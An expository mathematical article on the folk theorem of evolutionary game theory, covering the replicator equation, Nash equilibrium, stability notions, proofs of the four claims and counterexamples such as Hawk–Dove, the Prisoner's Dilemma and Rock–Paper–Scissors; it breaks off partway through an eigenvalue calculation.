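# The Evolutionary Folk Theorem and the Positive Correlation Condition

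## Population games, motion and stability

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how the mix of behaviours in a large population changes when successful behaviours spread at the expense of unsuccessful ones. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain conflict between animals, and economists later took it up for markets, conventions and traffic. Much of it concerns Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody could do better by switching strategy. Classical game theorists usually assume that players understand the game and reason their way to an equilibrium. Evolutionary game theorists instead study whether people or animals still reach one when they follow simple rules, such as copying someone who seems to be doing well or behaving as their parents did, and none of them ever computes an equilibrium.

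*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) presents the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory as four claims about one particular law of motion, the replicator equation. Positive Correlation is a much weaker requirement on how a population moves. It requires only that whenever the population is moving, the growth rates of strategies correlate positively with their payoffs. A large part of the subject is working out how much of the theorem still holds under this requirement alone.

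The evolutionary folk theorem has little in common with the better-known folk theorem for repeated games apart from the name. The repeated-games theorem describes which outcomes can be sustained in equilibrium when the same players meet repeatedly and can punish or reward each other for past actions.

John Nash's doctoral thesis already included a "mass action" interpretation of equilibrium that does not require clever players. Weibull (1998) quotes it at length in *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?* Nash imagined large populations of participants who need not know the structure of the game and who merely "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages" of their strategies. Economists have long made a similar argument that firms behave as if they maximised profit, because firms that fail to do so go out of business. In Weibull's paper, a non-economist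 friend asks why economists don't prove this if it is their justification. Mailath (1998) raised the issue more bluntly in the title *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, and for some games the answer is no.

### States, payoffs and equilibria

Each member of a very large population uses one pure strategy from a finite list, 1 to n. A population state x = (x_1, …, x_n) lists the share of the population using each strategy. The shares are nonnegative and sum to one, so the possible states form a line segment when there are two strategies and a triangle when there are three. At the corner e_i, everyone uses strategy i.

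A population game is a rule F that gives the payoff F_i(x) of each strategy i at each state x. Sandholm (2009) lists the features of such situations in *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*. There are many agents, each too small to affect the others noticeably, and they fall into finitely many roles. We consider a single role for now. Payoffs depend on how many agents choose each strategy, not on who they are, and vary continuously with the state. When commuters choose between roads, for example, each driver's delay depends on how many others take the same road.

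The average payoff in the population is

F̄(x) = x_1F_1(x) + … + x_nF_n(x),

and a strategy's excess payoff is F_i(x) − F̄(x).

Most of the literature studies agents who meet at random in pairs to play a game with payoff matrix A, where A_ij is the payoff to strategy i against strategy j. The expected payoff of strategy i is then the sum of A_ij x_j over all j, or F(x) = Ax in vector form. These payoffs are linear in the shares x_j, which keeps the mathematics simple. In traffic, payoffs are usually nonlinear because delays stay roughly flat until a road fills up, then climb quickly.

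The running example is the Hawk–Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price made famous in 1973. Two animals contest a resource worth 2. A Hawk fights and a Dove backs down. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets 0, while two Doves get 1 each. Two Hawks fight until one is injured and gets −4, and the other takes the resource, so each expects (2 − 4)/2 = −1. If h is the share of Hawks, then Hawks earn 2 − 3h on average and Doves earn 1 − h.

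A state x is a Nash equilibrium when every strategy in use earns the highest payoff available:

if x_i > 0, then F_i(x) ≥ F_j(x) for every strategy j.

All strategies in use must therefore earn the population's average payoff, and no unused strategy can earn more. In Hawk–Dove, the only Nash equilibrium is h = 1/2, where both strategies earn 1/2. A population of Doves is not an equilibrium, because a lone Hawk would earn 2 while the Doves earn 1. A population of Hawks is not one either, because a lone Dove would earn 0 while the Hawks earn −1. If two players know which of them is which, there are further equilibria in which one fights and the other yields, but these cannot arise in a single population whose members cannot condition on their role. Every population game has at least one Nash equilibrium (Sandholm, 2015, *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*); the general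 proof uses a fixed-point theorem.

A strict equilibrium is a corner e_k at which every other strategy would earn less than strategy k: F_k(e_k) > F_j(e_k) for all j ≠ k. The Hawk–Dove game has no strict equilibrium. In one coordination game, two agents each earn 1 if both choose the first strategy, 2 if both choose the second, and 0 if they differ. This game has a strict equilibrium at each corner. It also has a mixed Nash equilibrium, with two thirds of the population on the first strategy, which is not strict because both strategies earn the same there.

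### Motion, rest and stability

None of these definitions involves time. An evolutionary dynamic brings it in: it is a rule that assigns to each population game a differential equation

dx/dt = V(x),

where the component V_i(x) is the growth rate of strategy i, the speed at which its share changes. The growth rates sum to zero, because one strategy's gain in share is a loss for the others, and a strategy whose share is already zero cannot have a negative growth rate. The usual theory adds a smoothness condition, Lipschitz continuity, under which the difference in velocity between two states never exceeds some fixed multiple of the distance between them. This guarantees exactly one trajectory forward from each starting state. A dynamic may come from births and deaths, or from rules by which individuals revise their strategies.

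A rest point is a state x where V(x) = 0, so a population that starts there stays there. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Weibull, 1995) proves that if a trajectory converges to a state, that state must be a rest point. If the velocity at the limit were not zero, then by continuity the velocities at all nearby states would have nearly the same direction and speed, and the trajectory would move past the limit instead of converging to it. An interior trajectory is one that starts with every strategy in use.

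Some rest points are precarious, like a pencil balanced on its tip. Three terms sort them out.

- A state x is Lyapunov stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close. Precisely, for every neighbourhood O of x there is a neighbourhood O′ such that every trajectory starting in O′ remains in O for all later time.
- It is attracting if it has a neighbourhood from which every trajectory converges to it.
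- It is asymptotically stable if it is both Lyapunov stable and attracting.

A rest point with closed loops around it, like the orbits of planets, is Lyapunov stable without being attracting. The opposite case is harder to believe in, since one would think that a state drawing in everything near it must be stable. It need not be. Let a point move round a circle, with its angle θ changing at the speed

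dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ.

The speed is zero at θ = 0 and positive everywhere else, so θ = 0 is the only rest point. From any other position the point moves counterclockwise and converges to θ = 0, which is therefore attracting. But a point that starts at a small positive angle has to travel round the circle to get back. It takes about 200 units of time to reach the far side from an angle of 0.01 radians, and about 2,000 from 0.001 radians. Because the point reaches the far side however small its positive starting angle, the rest point is not Lyapunov stable. Weibull gives a version in the plane, in which trajectories from off the circle also wind towards the rest point.

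Such excursions are possible only with three or more strategies. With two, the states form a line segment, so a path that moves away from a state cannot circle back to it. Because these excursions can occur in larger games, the folk theorem has to specify which kind of stability it means.

### The replicator equation

The best-known evolutionary dynamic comes from biology. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced it in 1978, and Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund later named it after Richard Dawkins's word for things that get copied. Let y_i be the number of animals using strategy i and Y the total number. Offspring behave exactly as their single parent did. Payoffs are additional offspring per unit of time, on top of a background rate g (births minus deaths) that is the same for everyone. Then

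dy_i/dt = y_i (g + F_i(x)),

and adding up over all strategies gives dY/dt = Y (g + F̄(x)). The share of strategy i is x_i = y_i/Y, and the quotient rule gives its rate of change:

dx_i/dt = (dy_i/dt)/Y − x_i (dY/dt)/Y = x_i (g + F_i(x)) − x_i (g + F̄(x)).

The background rate cancels, leaving the replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i (F_i(x) − F̄(x)).

Strategies that do better than average gain share, and those that do worse lose it. In Hawk–Dove the equation reduces to dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h). Hawks increase when they are less than half the population and decrease when they are more, so from any starting point with both types present the population tends to the Nash equilibrium at h = 1/2. The average payoff can fall along the way, because a strategy that does better than average may lower the payoffs of those who meet it. In this game the average payoff is 1 − 2h², which falls from nearly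 1 to 1/2 as Hawks spread through a population of Doves.

The derivation assumes that every type has the same background rate. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, argue that biologists have applied the replicator equation, still the most widely used in the field, to many systems where this assumption probably fails. Adding each type's background rate to its payoff would correct the equation if growth depended only on the types' shares of the population. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard ecological model of competing types, growth depends on absolute numbers. If background rates differ and the population cannot grow without limit, changes in the shares then depend on total population size, so an equation in the shares alone cannot describe them. An apparent Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the replicator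 equation predicts that defectors take over, can then end with cooperators and defectors coexisting. This is a serious objection to careless use of the equation in biology, but it does not affect the mathematics. Certain rules of imitation also lead to the equation, so it does not rest on the biological derivation alone.

A feature of the replicator equation that matters a great deal for the folk theorem is that unused strategies stay unused. If x_i = 0, the right-hand side is zero. More fully, the solution satisfies

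x_i(t) = x_i(0) × exp( ∫₀ᵗ [F_i(x(s)) − F̄(x(s))] ds ),

and the exponential is always positive, so a share that starts at zero remains at zero and a share that starts above zero never reaches it, though it may shrink towards zero for ever. Sandholm proves the same for imitative dynamics in general, where no such formula need be at hand. Hold the missing strategy at zero and solve the equation for the others; the resulting path also satisfies the original equation, and since only one path leaves each state, it is the path the population takes.

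This makes sense for biological inheritance, because without mutation nobody inherits a behaviour that no parent has, and also for imitation. But it means that every corner is a rest point, however bad the strategy. A population of only Doves stays that way because there are no Hawks to reproduce. The same property also explains the attention to interior trajectories, along which every strategy is present.

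### Two growth rates

Dividing the growth rate V_i(x) by x_i gives the per-capita growth rate, which measures how fast a strategy grows in proportion to its current use. Weibull calls the per-capita rate the "growth rate", while Sandholm speaks of absolute and percentage growth rates.

Under the replicator equation the per-capita growth rate is just the excess payoff, so ranking strategies by per-capita growth ranks them by payoff. Ranking them by growth rate may not. Suppose three strategies earn 4, 3 and 1 and have shares of 1%, 50% and 49%:

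| Strategy | Share | Payoff | Per-capita growth rate | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4 | 1.97 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.485 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1 | −1.03 | −0.505 |

The average payoff is 2.03. Strategy 1 earns the highest payoff and grows fastest in proportion to its numbers, but it has so few users that strategy 2 gains population share about 25 times as fast.

Positive Correlation restricts the growth rates, whereas the conditions that Weibull studied restrict the per-capita rates. Per-capita rates suit reproduction and imitation, where new users of a strategy come from existing ones. They are less suitable for dynamics in which agents can adopt an unused strategy, because calculating that strategy's per-capita rate would require dividing by zero.

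### Evolutionarily stable states

Maynard Smith and Price had their own idea of stability, and it contains no differential equation at all. They pictured a population in which everyone uses the same strategy, possibly a mixed one, and looked for strategies that no small group of mutants could invade. Carried over to population states, the idea gives the evolutionarily stable state, or ESS: a state x that earns more than the population average at every other state near it. Formally, x has a neighbourhood in which every state y other than x satisfies

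x_1F_1(y) + … + x_nF_n(y) > y_1F_1(y) + … + y_nF_n(y).

The right-hand side is the average payoff in a population at y. The left-hand side is the average payoff to a tiny group that joins that population with its members spread over the strategies in the proportions x.

Their original definition is equivalent. First, x must be a Nash equilibrium. Second, if some nearby mix y does as well as x in a population at x, then x must do better than y in a population at y. In Hawk–Dove, a group split evenly between Hawks and Doves earns 3/2 − 2h on average in a population with a share h of Hawks, while the population averages 1 − 2h². The difference is 2(h − 1/2)², which is positive unless h = 1/2, so the even split is an ESS.

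Sandholm points out that comparing the average payoffs of groups is hard to reconcile with a theory in which individuals choose for themselves, and he values the ESS mainly as a sufficient condition for stability under various dynamics. Every strict equilibrium is an ESS, since near it the prevailing strategy still earns more than all others, and every ESS is a Nash equilibrium. Many games have no ESS. In Rock–Paper–Scissors with equal stakes for winning and losing, the only Nash equilibrium is the even three-way split, but a group divided that way earns exactly the population average at every other state, so the game has no ESS.

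## The four claims of the folk theorem and their proofs

For the replicator equation, the folk theorem consists of four claims:

1. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
2. Every Lyapunov stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.
3. If an interior trajectory converges to a state, that state is a Nash equilibrium.
4. Every strict equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

Claim 1 follows almost directly from the definitions. Claims 2 and 3 bear most directly on Nash's "mass action" idea, because they infer equilibrium from how the population moves. If a population that never reasons about the game settles at a rest point from a mixed start, or stays near one after any small disturbance, then nobody at that point could gain by switching strategies. Claim 4 infers the population's motion from the payoffs. Hofbauer and Sigmund introduce all four claims with the words "it is easy to see", and the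 proofs are short. They assume nothing about the payoffs except the smoothness already assumed, so they cover traffic as well as random matching.

A Prisoner's Dilemma will serve as the example. Two agents meet, and each cooperates or defects. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. In a population with a share c of cooperators, the payoffs are

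F_C = 3c and F_D = 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c,

so defectors always earn 1 + c more than cooperators. The only Nash equilibrium is universal defection. It is strict, because a lone cooperator among defectors earns 0 while they earn 1.

### Rest points and Claim 1

Under the replicator equation, a population is at rest when x_i(F_i(x) − F̄(x)) = 0 for every strategy i. This condition always holds for an unused strategy, since x_i = 0, but holds for a strategy in use only if its payoff equals the average. All strategies in use therefore earn the same payoff at a rest point. Conversely, if all strategies in use earn the same payoff, that payoff is the average, so the population is at rest.

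Sandholm (2013), in *Technical supplement to "Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics"*, calls such states restricted equilibria. A state x is a restricted equilibrium when

if x_i > 0, then F_i(x) ≥ F_j(x) for every strategy j with x_j > 0.

This is the definition of Nash equilibrium with the comparison limited to strategies already in use. Equivalently, x is a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies. Claim 1 follows because a strategy that earns at least as much as every other strategy also earns at least as much as the ones in use.

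Every corner is a restricted equilibrium, because only one strategy is in use there. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly two rest points, universal cooperation and universal defection, because cooperating and defecting never earn equal payoffs.

Every strategy is in use in the interior, so every interior rest point is a Nash equilibrium. When payoffs come from a matrix A, the interior rest points are the solutions of the linear equations (Ax)_1 = … = (Ax)_n with all shares positive, and for a typical matrix there is at most one. The same applies to any smaller set of strategies. A typical game with n strategies therefore has at most 2ⁿ − 1 rest points (seven when n = 3), one for each set of strategies in use. Rock–Paper–Scissors has four, which are the three corners and the even split, its Nash equilibrium.

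To find out whether a rest point z is a Nash equilibrium, one has to check only the strategies that are missing from it. Near z, the share of a missing strategy k changes at roughly the rate

dx_k/dt ≈ (F_k(z) − F̄(z)) x_k.

Its excess payoff at z is thus the exponential rate at which a small group of newcomers using k would grow or shrink. As Hofbauer and Sigmund note, these rates are eigenvalues of the linearised equation, and z is a Nash equilibrium exactly when none of them is positive. The rate for defection is 5 − 3 = 2 when everyone cooperates, and the rate for cooperation is 0 − 1 = −1 when everyone defects.

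Hofbauer and Sigmund also use the replicator equation to prove that every matrix game has a Nash equilibrium. They add a trickle of immigrants who use all n strategies equally often:

dx_i/dt = x_i (F_i(x) − F̄(x) − nε) + ε,

where ε is a small positive number. The growth rates still sum to zero, and an unused strategy now grows at the rate ε, so on the boundary all motion points inwards. A variant of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then yields an interior rest point z(ε). Setting the right-hand side to zero there and dividing by z_i gives

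F_i(z(ε)) − F̄(z(ε)) = nε − ε/z_i(ε) < nε

for every strategy i. As ε shrinks to zero, these rest points accumulate at some state where no strategy earns more than the average. At such a state every strategy in use must earn exactly the average, which is then the highest payoff available, so the state is a Nash equilibrium.

### Why populations leave other rest points

Claims 2 and 3 share one argument. Suppose that z is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium. All strategies in use at z earn the average F̄(z), and some strategy k earns more. Strategy k must be unused, so z_k = 0. Choose a positive number a smaller than its advantage F_k(z) − F̄(z). Payoffs are continuous, so z has a neighbourhood O throughout which

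F_k(x) − F̄(x) ≥ a.

Now take a trajectory that starts in O with at least a few users of strategy k. By the solution formula for the replicator equation, as long as the trajectory remains in O,

x_k(t) ≥ x_k(0) e^{at}.

A share cannot exceed 1, so the trajectory has to leave O by the time ln(1/x_k(0))/a at the latest.

Claim 2 follows because every neighbourhood of z contains states with x_k > 0, and every trajectory from such a state eventually leaves O, so z is not Lyapunov stable. Every Lyapunov stable rest point is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

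For Claim 3, suppose that an interior trajectory converges to z. A limit is always a rest point, so if z were not a Nash equilibrium, the argument would apply and the trajectory would stay in O from some time T onwards. Strategy k would still be present at time T, because an interior trajectory never loses a strategy, and its share would then grow at least as fast as e^{at}. But convergence to z requires that share to tend to zero. Weibull gives a slightly quicker proof that does not need z to be a rest point. At any state that is not a Nash equilibrium, the best strategy earns more than the average, whether or not anyone uses it. If the trajectory converged to such a state, that strategy's share would eventually grow exponentially forever, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed one.

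The argument holds only if some of the population uses strategy k at the start. If nobody does, the population may settle at an equilibrium of the game with strategy k removed, even if strategy k would earn far more there than the strategies in use.

Each claim covers states that the other does not. A Lyapunov stable state surrounded by closed orbits is not the limit of any trajectory except the constant one that starts there. An interior trajectory can also converge to a state that is not Lyapunov stable.

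Universal cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the escape goes. When 99% of the population cooperate, cooperators earn 2.97 and defectors 4.96, against an average of about 2.99. The share of defectors grows at a proportional rate of 1.97, close to the rate of 2 from the linearised equation. This game is simple enough to solve completely. The replicator equation reduces to

dc/dt = −c(1 − c²),

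and its solution from any start with some cooperators is

c(t) = 1/√(1 + Ke^{2t}), where K = 1/c(0)² − 1.

If everyone cooperates at the start, then K = 0 and nothing changes. If 1% defect at the start, defectors make up half the population after about 2.5 units of time and 99% of it after about 6.6. Starting with one defector in a million delays the halfway point only to about 7.1, because each tenfold cut in the initial share of defectors adds 1.15 units of time.

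Weibull's 1998 essay illustrates Claim 3 with a researcher who starts a simulation with every strategy present and goes for a cup of coffee. If the population has settled down by the time the researcher gets back, it is playing approximately a Nash equilibrium. However, a trajectory can stay near a rest point for a long time before leaving it. When the population starts with one defector in a million, 99.96% still cooperate after 3 units of time, so a researcher who came back then could wrongly conclude that the population had settled on cooperation.

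The replicator equation contains no mutation, but Claim 2 partly makes up for this by requiring stability. Weibull imagines a population at rest in which a small fraction suddenly switches to other strategies. If a strategy that was absent would have done better than those in use, its new users multiply and the population moves away from the rest state. This test covers only isolated shocks, since a population that is merely Lyapunov stable may drift under a series of small ones.

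### Why strict equilibria attract

For Claim 4, let everyone use strategy k at the strict equilibrium e_k. Every other strategy earns less there. By continuity there are positive numbers a and δ, with δ below 1, such that at every state with x_k > 1 − δ strategy k earns at least a more than each of the others. The average payoff is a weighted mean of the strategies' payoffs, so at these states

F_k(x) − F̄(x) = Σ_j x_j (F_k(x) − F_j(x)) ≥ a(1 − x_k),

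and therefore

dx_k/dt ≥ a x_k (1 − x_k).

The right-hand side is positive until everyone uses strategy k. If a trajectory starts in the region x_k > 1 − δ, x_k only rises, so the trajectory never leaves that region. The same holds for every smaller δ, and the corresponding regions shrink towards the corner, so e_k is Lyapunov stable. It is also attracting, because the share of the population using other strategies, 1 − x_k, falls at a proportional rate of at least a(1 − δ) and so tends to zero. These two properties make e_k asymptotically stable.

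In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors earn at least 1 more than cooperators at every state, so the population converges to universal defection from any state with some defectors, not only from states near the equilibrium. The average payoff is 1 + 3c − c², where c is the share of cooperators. If almost everyone cooperates at first, it falls throughout, from nearly 3 to 1. Claims 2 and 3 guarantee that no individual could do better by switching alone, but not that the population as a whole does well.

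The proof rests on finding a quantity, here x_k, that rises along every nearby trajectory and is largest at the equilibrium. Mathematicians call it a Lyapunov function. For an evolutionarily stable state p that mixes several strategies, no single share will do, but Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a product that does:

P(x) = x_1^{p_1} x_2^{p_2} … x_n^{p_n}.

Let P be the product of the terms x_i^{p_i} over all strategies, which is just the share x_k when p is the corner where everyone plays strategy k. Under the replicator equation, the proportional rate of change of P is the sum of p_i(F_i(x) − F̄(x)) over all strategies. If p is an ESS, this sum is positive at every other state near p, by definition. From any nearby state, P therefore rises as the population converges to p, so every ESS is asymptotically stable.

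### Where the theorem came from

The stability result is the oldest part. In *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, Taylor and Jonker (1978) wanted to give the ESS an explicit law of motion. They called a state an equilibrium when all strategies in use have equal fitness, which is a restricted equilibrium in the present terms, so universal cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma would qualify. Their main theorem concerns what they called a regular ESS. Unused strategies must earn strictly less than those in use, and any group that changes its mix of the strategies already in use must be at a definite disadvantage. They linearised the equation and showed that small disturbances of a regular ESS die away exponentially. A strict equilibrium is always a regular ESS, because the second condition holds trivially when only one strategy is in use. Their theorem therefore already contained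 Claim 4, although they compared their equation with the biologists' ESS and not with Nash equilibrium.

The link to Nash equilibrium came in the following decade. Bomze (1986), in *Noncooperative Two-Person Games in Biology*, compared the equilibrium notions of evolutionary biology with the solution concepts game theorists had devised for rational players. Weibull credits him with Claim 2 and with the stronger result that, in a matrix game, an asymptotically stable state must be a perfect equilibrium. A perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that also survives some sequence of small mistakes by the players. Nachbar (1990), in *"Evolutionary" selection dynamics in games*, studied a class of processes that includes the replicator equation, and Weibull credits him with the first proof of Claim 3.

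Weibull's 1995 textbook collected the results for economists. In 2003 Hofbauer and Sigmund listed all four claims and noted that people sometimes call them the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory, citing a book the mathematician Ross Cressman published that year.

Authors count different numbers of claims, mostly because they group the same results differently. Weibull proves Claims 1 to 3 in a section on Nash equilibrium, so a reader of that section alone will count three. He leaves asymptotic stability to a later section on the ESS, where strict equilibria are a special case. Sandholm combines Claims 2 and 3 into the single statement that a rest point which is not a Nash equilibrium is neither Lyapunov stable nor the limit of any interior trajectory. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a survey, keeps the same four claims as Hofbauer and Sigmund. *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory*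 (2025) has three numbered claims, with evolutionarily stable equilibria in place of strict ones, and adds the result on interior trajectories separately.

Some versions differ in substance. Replacing the strict equilibrium with the ESS strengthens Claim 4, because the claim then also covers the even split in Hawk–Dove. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) has a stronger fourth claim, that a state is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict equilibrium. That version applies to games between several populations. It would be false for a single population, because the even split in Hawk–Dove is asymptotically stable there but is not a strict equilibrium.

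*A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (Chen, Yi and Ma, 2026) has a more troublesome variant as its third claim, that every limit point of an interior trajectory is a Nash equilibrium. A limit point is a state that the trajectory comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. A trajectory that converges has only one, but a trajectory that follows a closed loop has every state on the loop as a limit point. In Rock–Paper–Scissors with equal stakes, all interior trajectories are closed loops around the even split, except the one that stays there. None of the states on these loops is a Nash equilibrium, so the claim is false as worded. The proof of Claim 3 works only if the trajectory enters the neighbourhood O and stays there, but a looping trajectory leaves before strategy k has grown very much.

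### No promise of convergence

Claim 3 applies only if a trajectory converges, and the theorem guarantees convergence only from states near a strict equilibrium (Claim 4). Many games have no strict equilibrium, and for those that do, Claim 4 does not specify the size of the region from which trajectories converge. In a game with several strict equilibria, the starting point determines which one the population reaches, if any.

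Claim 3 can also help prove that a population never settles. Suppose that a game has only one Nash equilibrium and that interior trajectories starting elsewhere move away from it. If one of them converged, its limit would have to be that equilibrium, so none of them converges. This happens in Rock–Paper–Scissors when a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it. Hofbauer and Sigmund plot a case with payoffs of 0.55 for a win and −1 for a loss, in which the population spirals outwards and passes ever closer to the three corners in turn. They call it the simplest example in which Nash equilibrium fails to describe the outcome of the replicator equation.

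*Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) takes such behaviour as a reason to drop static solution concepts altogether for populations that evolve in response to each other, and to look for dynamic ones. Weibull asks only whether play is still rational in a weak sense when a trajectory does not converge, with strictly dominated strategies dying out. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy or mix of strategies does better whatever the rest of the population does. Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that, under the replicator equation, the shares of such strategies tend to zero along every interior trajectory.

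## Games in which the converse claims fail

Hofbauer and Sigmund state that the converses of all four claims fail. The converse of Claim 1 fails at corners such as universal cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the population is at rest only because nobody defects yet. The other failures matter more for using Nash equilibrium as a prediction, because they involve Nash equilibria that a population may leave or never reach. All calculations in this section use the replicator equation.

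### An equilibrium that populations leave

In the coordination game from the first section, the payoffs are F_1 = x_1 and F_2 = 2x_2, which are equal when x_1 = 2/3 and x_2 = 1/3. With x_2 = 1 − x_1, the replicator equation becomes

dx_1/dt = x_1(1 − x_1)(3x_1 − 2).

The right-hand side is negative when x_1 is below 2/3 and positive when it is above, so every population that starts away from the equilibrium moves further from it. Near the equilibrium, the distance from it grows exponentially at a rate of 2/3. If 66% of the population starts on the first strategy, that share falls to 1% after about 8 units of time, while a starting share of 67% rises to 99% after about 10. The mixed equilibrium is therefore Nash but not Lyapunov stable, and the converse of Claim 2 fails.

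This equilibrium is hard to rule out with classical game theory. Many refinements of Nash equilibrium, including perfection, test whether an equilibrium survives small mistakes. As Weibull notes, the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game passes all such tests because every strategy is in use there. However, it is unstable under the replicator equation.

Strictly speaking, the same equilibrium does not refute the converse of Claim 3, because one interior trajectory does converge to it: the constant one that starts there. A simpler game will do. Let two agents earn 1 each if both choose the first strategy and nothing otherwise, so that F_1 = x_1 and F_2 = 0. If everyone uses the second strategy, a lone user of the first would also earn nothing, so the state is a Nash equilibrium. But the replicator equation gives

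dx_1/dt = x_1²(1 − x_1),

which is positive whenever both strategies are in use. Every interior trajectory ends at the opposite corner.

This game is also a counterexample to a weaker converse. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* points out that the proof of Claim 2 needs much less than Lyapunov stability, only that every neighbourhood of the state contains an interior trajectory that never leaves it. Claim 3 follows from the same condition, because a convergent trajectory eventually stays inside any given neighbourhood of its limit. A Nash equilibrium need not meet even this condition. In the game above, every interior trajectory that starts near the second corner moves away and does not return.

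### A limit that is not stable

The rest point on the circle in the first section was attracting but not stable. Something similar can happen in a game. Weibull gives an example from his 1993 work with Klaus Ritzberger, in which every interior trajectory converges to a state that is not Lyapunov stable. It has three strategies and the payoff matrix

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
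| Strategy 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Strategy 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The payoffs are F_1 = x_2, F_2 = 2x_3 and F_3 = x_3. When everyone uses strategy 1, all three strategies earn 0, so the corner e_1 is a Nash equilibrium, though not a strict one.

Suppose first that nobody uses strategy 2. Then strategy 1 earns nothing and strategy 3 earns x_3, so

dx_3/dt = x_3²(1 − x_3).

The share of strategy 3 increases monotonically to 1 from any positive start, though slowly at first, taking about 100 units of time to get from 1% to 50%. Trajectories along this edge that start arbitrarily close to e_1 therefore converge to e_3, so e_1 is not Lyapunov stable.

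Now let every strategy be in use. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of two shares changes at a proportional rate equal to the difference between their payoffs, because the average payoff cancels. The ratio r = x_3/x_2 therefore changes at the proportional rate

F_3 − F_2 = −x_3,

so it always falls. The ratio q = x_2/x_1 changes at the proportional rate F_2 − F_1 = 2x_3 − x_2, which may have either sign. Dividing this rate by the first one eliminates time:

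(1/q) dq/dr = 1/r² − 2/r, and hence q = C e^{−1/r}/r²,

where the positive constant C depends on the starting point.

Since r is positive and falling, it has a limit. If that limit were positive, q and all three shares would also have positive limits. But r would then keep falling at a proportional rate bounded away from zero, so it would tend to zero, a contradiction. So r tends to zero. The exponential in the formula for q shrinks faster than r², so q tends to zero too. Both x_2/x_1 = q and x_3/x_1 = rq therefore tend to zero, and the population converges to e_1.

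The population can move far from the state in which everyone plays strategy 1 before converging to it. If 1% of the population starts on strategy 3, one agent in a hundred million on strategy 2 and the rest on strategy 1, strategy 3 grows to about 98% of the population. Strategy 2 then takes over, because it earns twice as much against strategy 3 as strategy 3 earns against itself. By then the share of strategy 1 has dropped to about 0.01%. But strategy 2 earns nothing against itself, while strategy 1 earns 1 against it, so once strategy 3 has dwindled the population drifts back to strategy 1.

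This population eventually ends up at e_1, but a tiny influx of strategy 3 can set off the whole excursion again. The long-run prediction therefore poorly describes what an observer will see after a disturbance.

### Stability without convergence

Rock–Paper–Scissors has the opposite defect. Let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Each strategy earns the share of the strategy it beats minus the share of the strategy that beats it. The three payoffs sum to zero, and so does the average payoff, since one agent's win is another's loss. The product x_1x_2x_3 therefore changes at the proportional rate

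F_1 + F_2 + F_3 − 3F̄ = 0,

which means that it never changes at all.

The product of the three shares reaches its maximum of 1/27 at the even split. Each smaller positive value corresponds to a closed curve around that point, and the curve shrinks towards the point as the value approaches 1/27. A population that starts near the even split therefore stays near it but gets no closer in the long run. If the shares start at 40%, 30% and 30%, each swings between 27% and 40% forever. If they start at 80%, 10% and 10%, each swings between about 3% and 80%. The time taken to complete a loop approaches 2π√3, or about 10.9 units, as the loops shrink.

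The even split is thus Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. If the gain from a win is slightly larger than the loss from a defeat, the population spirals inwards, and if it is slightly smaller, the population spirals outwards, as in the previous section. The loops also depend on the law of motion. Sandholm plots the same game under four other evolutionary dynamics, and the population converges to the even split under each.

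### How far the ESS repairs Claim 4

The even split in Hawk–Dove is asymptotically stable but not strict, and the previous section extended Claim 4 to cover it by replacing strict equilibria with evolutionarily stable states (ESSs). Taylor and Jonker had shown that an ESS is asymptotically stable under a regularity condition. Hofbauer et al. (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, showed that the condition is unnecessary, using the product P(x) of the terms x_i^{p_i} for a candidate state p.

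P is largest at p because the logarithm is concave. Summing over the strategies in use at p,

Σ p_i ln(x_i/p_i) ≤ ln Σ x_i ≤ 0,

with equality only when x = p. As the previous section explained, P rises at every other state near p if p is an ESS. Hofbauer et al. proved the reverse as well, so that p is an ESS exactly when P rises at all of those states. Their conclusion is slightly weaker than Taylor and Jonker's, since it guarantees that small disturbances die away but not that they do so exponentially.

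If a state is not an ESS, all that follows is that P does not always rise near it. The population may still converge, and some other quantity may rise on the way. Weibull's example is the game

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Strategy 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

at the state z = (3/18, 8/18, 7/18). The payoffs there are

F_1 = (3 + 40)/18, F_2 = (8 + 35)/18 and F_3 = (15 + 28)/18,

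all equal to 43/18, so z is a Nash equilibrium. With three strategies in use, it is not strict.

To test its stability, let u and v be small deviations of x_1 and x_2 from their values at z, with x_3 making up the difference. To a first approximation the replicator equation becomes

du/dt = (4/9)u + (5/4)v,
dv/dt = −(40/27)u − (2/3)v.

The matrix of coefficients has trace −2/9 and determinant 14/9. Its eigenvalues therefore solve λ² + (2/9)λ + 14/9 = 0, which gives

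λ = −1/9 ± (5√5/9)i.

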